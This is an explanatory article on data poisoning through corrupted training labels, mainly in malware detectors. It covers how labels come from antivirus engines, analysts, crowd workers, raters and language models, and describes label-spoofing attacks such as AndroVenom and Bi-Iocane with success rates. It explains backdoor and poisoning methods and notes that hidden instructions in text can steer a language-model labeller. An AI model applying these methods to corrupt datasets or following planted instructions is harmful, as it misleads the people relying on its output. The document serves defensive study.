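# Data poisoning and the limits of data-labelling quality control

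## What is a label, and what does it mean to poison training data?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. Spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers learn from large collections of examples, which their builders often gather from the open internet, users or outside vendors. Anyone who can add examples, or influence the answers attached to them, gains some influence over the model. A malware author, for example, profits directly when a detector learns to treat malware as harmless. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of industry practitioners who feared poisoning significantly more than other attacks on machine learning.

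### Learning from labelled files

Suppose a company wants a program that tells malicious software from harmless software. Its engineers collect 100,000 files and mark each one "malicious" or "benign". That mark is the label, and the annotator is the person or program that assigns it, such as a human analyst or an antivirus engine. Collecting and labelling data in a controlled setting takes time and money that many organisations lack. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues note in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2023) that builders of security systems may instead download labelled data from an outside vendor. Their example for malware is VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines.

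The engineers then turn each file into features, which are measurements such as its size, the system functions it calls or the byte strings it contains. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters until its answers disagree with the labels as little as possible. Write x_i for the features of file i, y_i for its label, f_θ for the model with parameters θ, and ℓ for the loss, a penalty that grows as the model's answer departs from the label. Training looks for

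θ* = argmin_θ Σ_i ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

that is, the parameters with the smallest total penalty over all the training files. This is supervised learning, meaning learning from examples that come with answers. Whether a file really steals passwords appears nowhere in the formula. Only y_i does, and if y_i is wrong, training pushes the model towards the wrong answer just as hard as it would have pushed towards the right one.

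Engineers use "ground truth" to mean the labels they treat as correct, even though those labels can be wrong. If they rely on antivirus engines for labels and every engine misses a new password stealer, the ground truth for that file is "benign".

Before training, the engineers set aside part of the collection, say 20,000 of the 100,000 files, as a test set. They run the trained model on these unseen files and count how often its answer matches the label. If the score is high enough, they assume the model will do equally well on other files and put it to use. But the test labels usually come from the same annotators as the training labels, so a mistake that runs through the whole collection appears in both sets. When a model that has learned the mistake repeats it on the test, the answer is counted as correct.

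### Poisoning, noise and evasion

Wrong labels are common even without an attacker. A tired analyst clicks the wrong button, or an antivirus engine has no signature yet for a new strain. These accidental errors are called label noise. Nobody can tell noise from poison by looking at one entry, because a malicious file marked "benign" looks the same in the dataset whether an analyst slipped or a criminal arranged it. But an attacker picks the entries that will change the model in a way that helps the attack. Accidental errors often follow patterns too, since annotators have habits, but nobody chooses them for their effect on the model. A training method that copes well with accidental errors may therefore cope badly with far fewer deliberate ones.

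In an evasion attack, the malware author leaves the detector alone and alters the malware until the detector classifies it as harmless. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage. It also separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model's parameters directly. Evasion exploits mistakes the model already makes, while poisoning adds new ones that reach every customer who installs the detector. The victim model is the model trained on the corrupted data, together with its features and training procedure. How much damage a given poison does depends heavily on the victim model.

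### What the attacker wants

The least targeted attacks aim to lower a model's overall accuracy. Researchers call these indiscriminate or availability attacks, because the owner of a detector that flags every third legitimate program will switch it off. They often require a lot of poisoned data. Vassilev and colleagues point out that simply flipping labels may mean changing a large percentage of the training data. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100 papers in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* and thought it still unclear whether such attacks could seriously damage deep neural networks in practical settings. Indiscriminate attacks are also easy to notice, since the model's owner sees the errors.

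A targeted attack tries to cause wrong answers on chosen inputs. The malware author wants one particular program to pass as benign and would prefer the detector to work normally otherwise, so that nobody investigates. Cinà and colleagues open their 2023 article with an example from spam filtering. A dishonest competitor floods a customer with spam that mentions a rival supplier's name, until the customer's filter associates the name with spam and discards the supplier's genuine offers. An attacker may also target all inputs that share certain features, such as every malware program built with one toolkit. Researchers call this subpopulation poisoning.

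In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to respond to a pattern, called the trigger, and to behave normally without it. The standard demonstration is BadNets, by Gu and colleagues in 2017, where a yellow sticker made a traffic-sign classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. In a malware detector, the trigger could be a sequence of bytes that has no effect on what the program does. A backdoor is harder to carry out than a targeted attack because someone must place the trigger in both the training data and the file submitted later. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. However, the attacker does not have to decide in advance which file to protect, since the same trigger can work for malware that nobody has written yet.

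### What the attacker controls

What an attacker can change in a dataset matters as much as the attacker's goal, and it matters more to anyone who checks labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they alter the labels, the examples or both.

Label flipping is a form of poisoning that changes only the labels and leaves the files as they were. Something similar has happened outside the laboratory. Cinà and colleagues mention a group of extremists who tried to corrupt Google's image search by submitting pictures of portable ovens on wheels tagged as Jewish baby strollers.

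A malware author can usually control training examples but not their labels, and Vassilev and colleagues use this case to explain why researchers should take control over examples alone seriously. Attackers can submit files to threat intelligence platforms, where security companies pool suspicious software, but antivirus signatures or some other outside process supplies the labels. If the attacker does harm with files whose labels a careful annotator would accept as correct, the attack is clean-label poisoning. An attacker who controls both examples and labels can add a trigger to a malicious file and mark it "benign", and most backdoor attacks work this way.

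The table shows what a competent labeller would find on opening one poisoned entry in the malware dataset.

| The attacker controls | Poisoned entry | What the labeller sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | An unaltered password stealer marked "benign" | A wrong label, no different from an honest mistake |
| Examples only | A harmless program with content added by the attacker, marked "benign" | A harmless program with the correct label |
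| Both | A password stealer containing the trigger, marked "benign" | A wrong label, and perhaps an odd byte pattern that means little until it turns up in other files |

When the attacker controls only the examples, the labeller has no error to find. Someone can find a flipped label if they open that entry among 100,000 and have the skill to judge it. Zhao and colleagues consider it impractical to inspect every sample thoroughly at the scale of deep learning.

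Knowing what an attacker controls is not enough to determine what the attacker can achieve. For instance, Zhao and colleagues cite a method called FLIP that plants a backdoor by changing only labels, although introducing a trigger would seem to require tampering with the examples.

### Three measurements, and what accuracy leaves out

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls or alters. If 800 of the company's 80,000 training files are poisoned, the rate is 1%. Cinà and colleagues, in the 2022 survey, count anything up to 10% as a small amount of poisoning and up to 30% as medium. Those thresholds are high for a company that takes in files from all over the world. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's target inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. An attacker who tries 50 files containing the trigger and gets 45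 past the detector has a success rate of 90%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on untampered test data. If the detector classifies 19,600 of 20,000 such files correctly, its clean accuracy is 98%.

Suppose a targeted attack succeeds, and the detector passes the one program the attacker cares about. That program is new, so it is not in the test set, and clean accuracy can stay at 98%. Even if the test set had included a correctly labelled copy, accuracy would have fallen by only one file in 20,000, or 0.005 of a percentage point. The test can also miss a backdoor. Ordinary files do not contain the trigger, so the engineers can run all 20,000 of them without activating the backdoor.

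This is no accident of small numbers. The attacker can make good clean accuracy part of the plan, as the formulas in the 2022 survey by Cinà and colleagues make explicit. Let V be a set of clean files, V_t the attacker's target files with the answers that the attacker wants, and L(V, θ*) the model's loss on V after training on the poisoned data. An indiscriminate attacker chooses the poison to

maximise L(V, θ*)

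while a targeted attacker chooses it to

minimise L(V, θ*) + L(V_t, θ*).

The first term of the targeted attacker's sum is the error on clean files, which both the attacker and the company want to keep small. Both therefore want a high score on the test set, so a score of 98% is no evidence against a targeted attack.

Clean accuracy does help detect indiscriminate attacks. Vassilev and colleagues say that these attacks usually show up in standard performance measures, though they add that a developer would rather stop the poison before training than discover it afterwards. Measuring clean accuracy also requires test labels that the attacker has not corrupted. If the same corrupted source labels both the training and test data, the engineers are no longer measuring clean accuracy.

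Defenders can't monitor the attack success rate instead unless they know the target files or the trigger. Researchers can report it because they carry out the attack themselves.

### Worms and spam

The field began in network security. In 2006 several groups were trying to automatically generate signatures for worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. A signature is a byte pattern that a firewall uses to recognise a worm. A system called Polygraph took network traffic that another tool had labelled suspicious and extracted the strings that the worm's copies had in common. Its developers knew that some of this traffic would be mislabelled and reported that Polygraph tolerated at least 80% noise. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) simulated a worm that sends a decoy with each real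 copy. The decoy resembles the worm but lacks the bytes needed to break in, and the labelling tool marks both as suspicious. One decoy per copy made the traffic only 50% noise, but that was enough to stop Polygraph from reliably producing useful signatures.

This is partly an argument for better labelling. Later that year, in *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song acknowledged that the decoys would fail against an initial classifier that never mistook a decoy for a worm. But they also showed that an attacker could obstruct Polygraph, which Newsome had helped to design, even when every label was correct, by planting misleading features in the genuine worm samples. They estimated that a worm Polygraph would otherwise have stopped after it infected 0.5% of vulnerable machines could reach 33%. They observed that most learning methods assume training data comes from an indifferent source, such as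 nature, or from a helpful teacher, whereas a worm's author is malicious.

In 2008 Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores an email by the words in it. As Goldblum and colleagues describe the attack, the spammer fills spam messages with words that are common in legitimate mail. Every poisoned message is correctly labelled as spam, but the filter learns from them to associate those common words with spam, so it begins to send legitimate mail to the spam folder.

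Accounts differ on which work on data poisoning came first. Vassilev and colleagues name the worm-signature attack by Perdisci's group, Zhao and colleagues credit a 2006 paper by Barreno and others, and the 2022 survey by Cinà and colleagues lists both alongside the work of Newsome's group. All three come from computer security. Each of these early attacks relied on rules of thumb fitted to one system, and according to the survey, a general mathematical formulation followed only in 2012. Targeted and backdoor attacks appeared in 2017. Most of the literature since then has used photographs, whose labels almost anyone can check by looking, whereas checking the label on a malware sample takes an analyst or an antivirus engine.

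## How are labels made, and who can influence them?

Security researchers often assume that labelling is slow and expensive, and many have proposed ways to reduce the work. Braun, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2023), in *Understanding the Process of Data Labeling in Cybersecurity*, found no earlier study of the process from the practitioner's perspective. They interviewed five experts about problems in their labelling routines, then used the answers to design a survey of 13 practitioners at large security companies. They also ran small experiments, including one on deliberately flipped labels.

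CloudSec Weekly's *Data Labeling in Cybersecurity*, a newsletter summary of the study, reports that labelling often took more than 30% of a project's life cycle, though the practitioners found the cost hard to estimate because they spread the work over other tasks. They did most of it by hand and kept revising datasets as threats changed. They also had trouble establishing ground truth, since a long and careful intrusion by a skilled group may leave no clear sign of the correct label. According to the summary, 31% of those surveyed did not know about active learning, a method in which the model picks the examples a person should label next. That is four people in a survey of 13, which is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Some who used active learning warned that relying on the model's suggestions could create blind spots.

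### Asking an expert

The obvious way to get a correct label is to ask an expert. *Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (2025) collects estimates from software engineering of how fast experts produce labels that other experts would accept. The usual rate was 10 to 20 an hour. At 20 an hour, labelling 100,000 files would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Malware analysts may dismiss obvious cases much faster, but hard cases can take far longer.

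Experts inside companies are also hard to reach. For *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023), ten analysts labelled redacted emails in eight rounds of 20, and collecting the answers took several weeks. Privacy rules and limited security clearance hid some of the information, so the analysts couldn't use all of their knowledge. *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024) describes similar case studies, and the researchers had no reason to think these analysts were less expert than those at similar large companies. Agreement between the analysts was still relatively low, and frequent disagreement among honest experts makes a single dishonest label hard to notice.

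*End to End Active Learning for Computer Security Experts* (Beaugnon, Chifflier and Bach, 2018) criticises most research on active learning for treating annotators as "mere oracles" who supply the truth on request. It still recommends the method, because public datasets go out of date quickly and often do not match the conditions in a particular organisation. But in active learning the model's scores determine which files an expert sees, so a person may never look at the others.

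### Combining antivirus verdicts

Developers of malware detectors commonly take their labels from antivirus engines instead, a habit that attackers can exploit, as researchers show in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026). VirusTotal passes a submitted file to more than 70 engines and returns their verdicts without adding one of its own. Whoever builds the dataset has to turn these verdicts into a single label, usually with a threshold. Let v_ij be 1 if engine j flags file i as malicious and 0 if it does not. For a threshold t,

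y_i = "malicious" if Σ_j v_ij ≥ t, and "benign" otherwise.

If 34 of 72 engines flag a file, the file is labelled malicious at a threshold of t = 4 and benign at t = 40, even though the engines' verdicts are the same.

*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) examined 115 papers from 2008 to 2018 that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained their method clearly, 82 used a threshold, and 50 of those counted a file as malicious if even one engine flagged it. Ten papers relied on a few engines with a good reputation, but researchers disagreed about which engines were reputable. One group trusted five engines, only two of which were on another group's list. Verdicts change over time, but 104 of the 115 papers used verdicts from only one moment.

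To find out how much antivirus verdicts change, Zhu and colleagues took 14,423 Windows files that reached VirusTotal for the first time on 31 August 2018 and had 65 engines rescan them every day for more than a year. The engines reversed over half of their changes in verdict the next day. Engine updates explained most changes, but in about 15% of cases the same version of an engine gave different verdicts on consecutive scans. From day 50 until the end of the study, only 9.37% of the files kept the same verdict from every engine.

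Using a threshold prevents much of this instability. If 30 engines flag a file, two of them can stop flagging it without changing the label at t = 4. Zhu and colleagues found that the combined labels were more likely to be stable at thresholds from 2 to 39. The popular threshold of one is outside that range because a single false alarm can change the label.

The engines' verdicts are not independent, either. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines with almost identical verdicts, including a cluster of five that contained BitDefender and GData. If all five flag a file because of the same mistake, the file passes a threshold of four even when every other engine labels it harmless. Some other engines' verdicts tended to follow those of competitors after a delay. Zhu and colleagues recommend giving less weight to such redundant votes.

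The best threshold also changes over time. *Maat* (2020) compared thresholds on hand-labelled Android apps. On the newer apps, a threshold of three or four engines gave more accurate labels than one engine or half the engines, but the accuracy of such fixed thresholds shifted within four months. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) attributes part of the problem to VirusTotal, which changes the set of engines it uses on the same app. The problem was worst for recently developed malware. *MH-1M* (2025), which presents a later Android dataset, recommends a threshold of four, but anyone who adopts that number should recheck it on current scans.

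Waiting before assigning a label is another common precaution. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) advise researchers to delay labelling until the ground truth is stable. Zhu and colleagues recommend scanning a file on three consecutive days to expose short-lived changes in its verdicts, but found little benefit in following them for months. For *EMBER2024* (2025), a malware benchmark, researchers waited at least 90 days after a file's first appearance and used its latest verdicts. Waiting helps only if someone has rescanned the file in the meantime. At the time of the *Maat* research, VirusTotal did not rescan stored apps automatically, so users had to request new scans. Another user's request could therefore determine whether a dataset received an old verdict or a new one.

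### When stable verdicts are wrong

A label can stay the same for a year and still be wrong. To measure accuracy, Zhu and colleagues needed files they already knew to be malicious or harmless, without relying on antivirus engines. They disguised known ransomware with two commercial tools that legitimate developers also use to protect their code, and ran each new file to confirm that it still did harm. They also disguised two harmless programs and compiled another 156 that they left undisguised. On the undisguised programs, a threshold of between 2 and 15 engines worked well. On the disguised ones, several engines flagged harmless files, apparently without analysing them in depth. Even with only the reputable engines, it was hard to get more than 90% of the "malicious" labels right without missing half of the malware. The test used only 356 files and one kind of malware, so the exact figures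 may not apply to a large collection.

Engines also miss malicious sites and files. In *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested engines that scan web addresses and found that even the best vendors missed 30% of the phishing sites in the test. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a paper on a collection of Mac malware, reports files that no engine had flagged but that were later linked to malicious behaviour. It therefore does not treat undetected files as benign ground truth, but marks some as probably benign where there is evidence that the software came from a trustworthy source.

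Labels are even less reliable when a dataset names the malware's family, a group of related programs. Vendors use different names for the same family, and researchers need tools such as AVClass to reconcile them. *AndroTruth* (2025) reports that when researchers rescanned samples from Drebin, a widely used Android dataset, about 19% of the family labels differed from the original ones. *AndroTruth* instead took the families of its own 8,172 samples from experts' technical reports. For *RawMal-TF* (2025), another malware dataset, researchers planned to use VirusTotal for large-scale labelling but dropped the idea because they feared that a few dominant families would crowd out the rest.

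### Alerts that analysts close

Companies also produce labels as a by-product of other work. In a security operations centre, analysts review alerts from detection tools and close each one with a verdict, which the company can later use to train a model. Rapid7 (2021), a security vendor, calls such a centre "a massive data-labeling machine" and warns that well-meant shortcuts often ruin the data.

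Suppose an alert goes off hundreds of times a day because the company's own administrators use a remote-access tool. A manager tells the analysts to mark all of these alerts as benign, which shortens the queue. If an intruder later uses the same tool, the analysts will mark that alert as benign too, as instructed, and a model trained on their records will learn to ignore the intruder.

In BridgerWise Research's *AI in the SOC* (2026), a commercially sponsored survey of European practitioners, analysts ignored 24% of alerts or closed them without investigation. If a company's software records every closed alert as benign, much of that 24% becomes training labels that reflect no judgement about the alert. Research in software engineering suggests that such records can be unreliable. *How Low Can You Go?* (2025) cites work by Yu and others on technical debt, the shortcuts in code that developers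 leave to fix later. They found that 90% of the entries marked "false positive" were in fact true positives.

Machine learning also influences which alerts the analysts read. Boughton and Reid, in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, surveyed 58 security professionals and found extensive use of machine learning for sorting alerts. If a model mistakenly gives an alert a low score and a busy analyst closes it unread, that closure may become a "harmless" label in the next model's training data.

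Researchers can label a small collection more carefully. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) ran 49 malware samples in a sandbox, a closed environment that records what a program does. The labelling started from the sandbox vendor's automatic annotations. Two analysts then worked out the final labels independently and resolved every disagreement by discussion.

Agreement between two people is weaker evidence that a label is correct when both have seen the same suggestion. In *Revealing the True Indicators* (2025), junior analysts read threat reports and marked the details that pointed to an attack, such as a suspicious web address. They worked separately, but they could see labels and justifications from a tool called LANCE. The researchers later used the verified labels to measure LANCE's accuracy. If LANCE's justification for a wrong label had convinced the analysts, they could have agreed on that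 label, and the mistake would have raised LANCE's score.

### Attacks on a timetable

Researchers can label network traffic by launching the attacks themselves. They build a test network, run each attack at a planned time and record the traffic. A script then labels the records whose times match the timetable as malicious. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) describes this as a way to identify all of the malicious records with reasonable effort, though the traffic is artificial. Checking each record by hand takes a lot of work, while automatic detection tools miss attacks and flag harmless records.

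But the script can only label the records it receives. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded CIC-IDS2017, one of the most widely used collections of this kind, over five days in July 2017. A program called CICFlowMeter condensed the captured packets into flows, summaries of an exchange between two machines. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists the faults that users later found, including duplicated packets, badly constructed flows, inconsistent timestamps and labelling problems. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) also reports corrupted attack samples and a fundamental misunderstanding of TCP, the protocol that opens and closes most internet connections. A program that incorrectly identifies the end of a connection can split one exchange into two records. The script labels the second record malicious too if it falls within the time of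 the attack, even if it contains only a few leftover packets.

These errors affected published results. According to *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), Engelen and others documented the faults and released corrected data, and Lanvin and others showed that such errors substantially change the measured performance of detectors. The errors came from a flaw in one program, not an attack, and carried over into the work of everyone who used its output.

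An error rate for the whole dataset would also fail to show that one error can matter more in a small class than in a large one. In the 2026 study, the researchers removed duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from the corrected data, which left 1,715,197 flows. Only 36 of these belonged to an attack type called infiltration and 11 to Heartbleed, an attack on encryption software. One wrong label among the 11 would give Heartbleed an error rate of 9% but would barely change the overall rate. The researchers excluded both types from their experiments.

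Their cleaning also conflicts with a warning from Arp and colleagues, who say that researchers must not remove examples with uncertain labels from test data, because the test would no longer represent what the detector will meet in use. But keeping such examples also has a drawback, since no detector can classify two identical flows correctly if they carry opposite labels. Arp and colleagues count inaccurate labels among ten common pitfalls, and each of the 30 leading security papers they examined had at least three. They describe the underlying problem as a chicken-and-egg one, because researchers want to train a detector when they lack a reliable way to recognise attacks, but they need reliable labels to train it. Arp and colleagues recommend checking labels by hand where possible, either in a random sample or among the detector's false alarms.

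Newer methods rely less on timing. *LMDG* (2025) records which process on a computer started which other process, and labels the activity that descends from the attack. This depends on the researchers' system for launching the attacks automatically. Another tool, *AutoLabel*, reached 100% labelling accuracy in 29 scenarios, according to its developers, and took at most 96 minutes for each. Both results come from attacks that the researchers staged, whereas a company looking back at a real intrusion may not know where the attack began. There is also no agreed labelling procedure, as *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets* (2023) points out.

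### Crowd workers, contractors and users

Outside security, developers often divide labelling among many people on an online platform. *An Approach for Auto Generation of Labeling Functions for Software Engineering Chatbots* (2024) notes that a crowd works quickly but may lack knowledge of the subject, while experts are accurate but expensive. A company can't easily find a large group of people who know enough to label malware.

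Larger jobs go to labelling contractors. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) reports interviews with engineers who run machine-learning systems. The engineers often found that labellers disagreed, whether they were outsourced or in-house. One organisation had a team of its own experts check the outsourced labels and correct errors by hand. Another used machine-learning models to estimate label quality. Several engineers also said that the correct answers for a system already in use arrived after unpredictable delays, which made it hard to know in the meantime how well the system worked.

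Chatbot developers also need people to label preferences. A rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which scores new answers, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Honest raters can disagree about which answer is better, so a dishonest choice is even harder to identify than a wrong malware label.

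Users supply labels whenever they report a message as spam or complain that a security product has blocked a harmless file. Palo Alto Networks' *On Credible and Cyber-Contextual Labeling* (2024) lists customer feedback among the company's sources of labels, along with expert analysis, fixed rules and statistical models. Customers know things about their files that the vendor does not, but a malware author can also become a customer, and their complaint about a blocked file would look much like anyone else's. Google's image search was similarly open to submissions from the public, which the extremists exploited by submitting falsely tagged pictures.

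Security vendors usually have to combine several of these sources. *A Simple and Agile Cloud Infrastructure* (2020) describes a database that merges outside feeds such as VirusTotal with sandbox results and human labels. The rules for combining the sources are written as database queries, so engineers can change a rule and immediately update every affected label. This makes corrections easy, but it also gives anyone who can edit the rules more influence over the labels than any single annotator has.

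### Language models as annotators

Language models can now do part of the labelling. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a security system that combines the labels of several language models with human labels, known attack signatures and the labels that came with the data. The system sends people the examples with low or borderline confidence scores, along with detections from real customers. The paper calls for very accurate benign labels because a detector must raise very few false alarms. If a company tolerates one false alarm in 1,000 harmless inputs but 1% of its benign labels are wrong, the labels' error rate is ten times the false alarm rate it tolerates.

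Akkaya, Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *LLMDaL*, propose a similar arrangement for research data that combines a language model as the annotator with human feedback and a check on the model's confidence. Confidence scores help only if the model is unsure when it is wrong, because a confident mistake goes straight into the dataset.

Models already supply the main labels for some kinds of data. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) discusses records of coding agents, which are programs that write and run code with little supervision. For one collection of these records, researchers labelled 500 steps by hand as secure or insecure. A newer collection contains 6,000 sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, and its security labels come from model judges. Labelling that much material by hand would cost far more, but people can't easily check the models' labels either.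 *How Low Can You Go?* cites recent studies that consider language models useful labelling assistants but not a final authority, and notes that someone still has to evaluate automatic labels against experts or logs.

Developers can also use a model as a teacher by training a second model, the student, on its answers. If the teacher wrongly labels one kind of file as harmless, the student will probably learn to do the same. Two crowd workers may make different mistakes that cancel out when a company compares their answers, but two requests to the same model often repeat one mistake. Anyone who writes a text can also try to influence its label by hiding instructions in the text, which the model may follow while labelling it.

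The table sets out who can influence the labels from each source, what those people can see and what kind of check is common.

| Source of labels | Who can influence a label | What they can see | Common check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert analysts | The analyst, and whoever selects the files | The file and its context, sometimes with details removed | A second analyst, with discussion of disagreements |
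| Combined antivirus verdicts | The file's author, the engine vendors, users who request rescans, and whoever sets the threshold | The file's author can look up the verdicts but may not know the threshold | Often only the threshold, sometimes a later scan |
| Closed alerts | The analyst, managers who set the rules for closing alerts, and anyone whose activity sets one off | The analyst sees the alert and related logs; an outsider sees only their own activity | Review of a sample, if the company has time |
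| Scripted network captures | The people who write the script and the program that builds the flows | The timetable, the test network and all of the traffic | Re-examination by other researchers after publication |
| Crowd workers | The worker, and whoever writes the instructions | One item at a time | Several answers per item, and gold questions, whose answers the company already knows |
| Labelling contractors | The contractor's staff and managers | The batch of data that the client sends | Verification by the client's experts, or a model that estimates label quality |
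| Preference raters | The rater, and whoever writes the guidelines | A question and the competing answers | Comparison with other raters |
| User feedback | Any user, including an attacker with an account | Their own files or messages, and how the product responds | Comparison with expert labels, rules and models |
| Language models | The model's developer, whoever writes its instructions, and the author of the text | The author sees only the text; whoever writes the instructions can see the whole dataset | Human review of low-confidence labels |

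## How can an attacker poison a model through its source of labels?

An attacker can get wrong labels into a malware dataset without breaking into the company that owns it, because the company takes its labels from antivirus engines. Anyone can submit a file to VirusTotal and read the engines' verdicts. If the engines misjudge the file, the company may later download it with the wrong verdict and train on both. Chatbot developers also depend on outsiders' judgement when they pay raters or collect feedback from users.

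*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) calls the antivirus version of this attack label spoofing. The attacker changes only the file, but does so to make the annotator attach the wrong label. The paper distinguishes this from both label flipping and ordinary clean-label poisoning.

### Why engines and detectors disagree about a file

Antivirus engines still rely on signatures, among other methods, because they are fast and rarely raise false alarms. A signature can be a short byte sequence from known malware or a fingerprint of a whole malicious file. One match is often enough for an engine to label a file malicious, even if the matching bytes are a tiny part of it.

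A machine-learning detector measures much more of the file than a signature does. For example, it might count how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. Suppose someone changes ten bytes in a malicious program of one million bytes. If the engine's signature covered those bytes, it no longer matches, and the engine may label the program harmless. But each of the detector's byte counts changes by at most ten, so its features stay almost the same.

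Let a(x) be the label that the engines give to file x, and φ(x) the features that the detector computes from it. The attacker needs an altered copy x′ for which

a(x′) ≠ a(x) while φ(x′) ≈ φ(x).

If x is malware and the engines don't flag x′, the company adds φ(x′) to its training data with the label "benign". Training then moves the model's output at φ(x′) towards "benign", and because φ(x) is very close to φ(x′), the output for x moves too. The attacker can then release x, even if it never appeared in the training data. One altered copy may have too little influence, so researchers who study these attacks usually add several slightly different ones.

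An attacker can also make the detector flag harmless software. The attacker adds a piece of known malware to a copy of a harmless program, the engines flag the copy, and the detector learns to flag the original. Researchers call this defamation. A company could use it against a rival's product, and Lan and colleagues suggest that a state could use it to suppress legitimate software. The engines are right that the copy contains something malicious, but the dataset's builder wrongly assumes that the copy therefore does something malicious.

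### Harmless Android apps marked as malware

Lan and colleagues tested defamation on Android apps with a method they call AndroVenom. They added a small, inactive piece of known malware to harmless apps, in a part of the app that common feature extractors do not read. The engines scanned the added malware, but the detectors' features did not change.

The researchers uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, and engines flagged every one. On average, 13 of 62 engines flagged each app, well above the threshold of four that some dataset builders use. The verdicts also placed each app in the same malware family as the added piece, so an attacker could choose the family label too. To check that rebuilding the apps had not caused the alarms, the researchers uploaded 20,284 apps that they had taken apart and rebuilt without adding anything. No engine flagged any of them.

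They simulated the rest of the attack to avoid contaminating a service that other researchers use. First they tried to make detectors generally worse by marking randomly chosen harmless apps as malicious. Poisoning 1% of the training data, or 328 apps, mostly did little damage. For detectors set to catch 95% of malware, the false alarm rate rose from 0.6% to 0.7% for a model built from decision trees and from 2.1% to 2.8% for a neural network. Poisoning 20% of the data raised these rates to 3.0% and 13.9%, but an attacker would have to get more than 6,500 altered apps into the dataset.

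The targeted attack needed far fewer poisoned samples. Lan and colleagues tried to get TikTok flagged as malicious by adding slightly changed copies of its features to the training data, all labelled malicious. They used five copies, or 0.015% of the training data, against three detectors built on one common feature set. Two of the detectors flagged TikTok in every run, and the third did so in 80% of runs. The detectors' performance on other apps hardly changed.

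That result applies to detectors allowed one false alarm per 100 harmless apps. At a limit of one per 1,000, an app needed a higher score to be flagged, and five copies had no effect on the first two detectors. One of these, a linear model, never flagged TikTok even with 1,000 copies. Detectors built on two other feature sets were still vulnerable at this stricter limit, with attack success rates of 90% and 80%. TikTok was the only target, and the copies existed only as lists of feature values, so the number needed for another app could be quite different.

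The researchers also tried a filter that removes an example if its nearest neighbours carry a different label, but it did not reliably stop the attack. A likely reason is that the copies of TikTok were one another's nearest neighbours and all carried the same wrong label.

AndroVenom has practical weaknesses. Altering an app invalidates its developer's digital signature, so antivirus companies could protect some well-known apps by keeping a list of genuine signatures. The altered copies also look identical to the originals only as long as detectors don't extract features from the part of the app that holds the added malware.

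### Attacks in both directions on Windows

*Weaponizing Ground Truth*, a 2026 preprint, describes Bi-Iocane, an attack on Windows malware detectors that does not rely on a blind spot. It alters files so slightly that most kinds of features barely change. The researchers assumed that the attacker can submit files and read the verdicts but knows nothing about the detector. Bi-Iocane can make malware look harmless and harmless programs look malicious.

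The researchers first tried to change the verdicts of 13 antivirus engines one at a time. They disturbed the patterns that each engine relied on, changing less than one byte in 10,000, and got malware past it in 91% of attempts on average. They were less consistent at making harmless programs look malicious. They found no usable pattern for three engines, and succeeded in 86% of attempts on the other ten.

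They then combined the 13 engines into a simulated labelling service. It marked a file benign only if all 13 engines passed it, so hiding malware meant getting it past every engine, while defaming a harmless program took only one alarm. The researchers tested the attack on eight detectors. Some read raw bytes, while others used the program's structure, its sequence of instructions or an image made from the file. The targets were 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs that the detectors had classified correctly before the attack. For each target, the researchers added between 5 and 100 poisoned files to the training data and retrained the detectors.

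The table gives the average attack success rate over the eight detectors.

| Poisoned files per target | Poisoning rate per target | Poisoning rate, all 60 targets | Malware passed as benign | Harmless programs flagged | All targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.220% | 54.17% | 58.33% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.404% | 69.58% | 71.25% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.955% | 83.73% | 80.42% | 82.08% |
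| 50 | 0.030% | 1.874% | 85.41% | 81.25% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.711% | 96.66% | 87.50% | 92.08% |

The preprint's main result is a success rate of 92.08% at a poisoning rate of 0.06% per target. But the researchers attacked all 60 targets at once, and the poisoned files together made up 3.711% of the training data. A separate test with one target at a time is better evidence for the 0.06% rate. Its targets were WannaCry, a well-known piece of ransomware, and the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus product. With 100 poisoned files, all eight detectors misclassified each target. With five poisoned files, four of the detectors classified WannaCry as harmless and six classified the Kaspersky program as malicious.

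Some of the results behind these averages were erratic, so the figure for any single detector is a rough guide. Against one detector that reads raw bytes, the success rate fell from 96.67% to 70% when the number of poisoned files per target doubled from 25 to 50.

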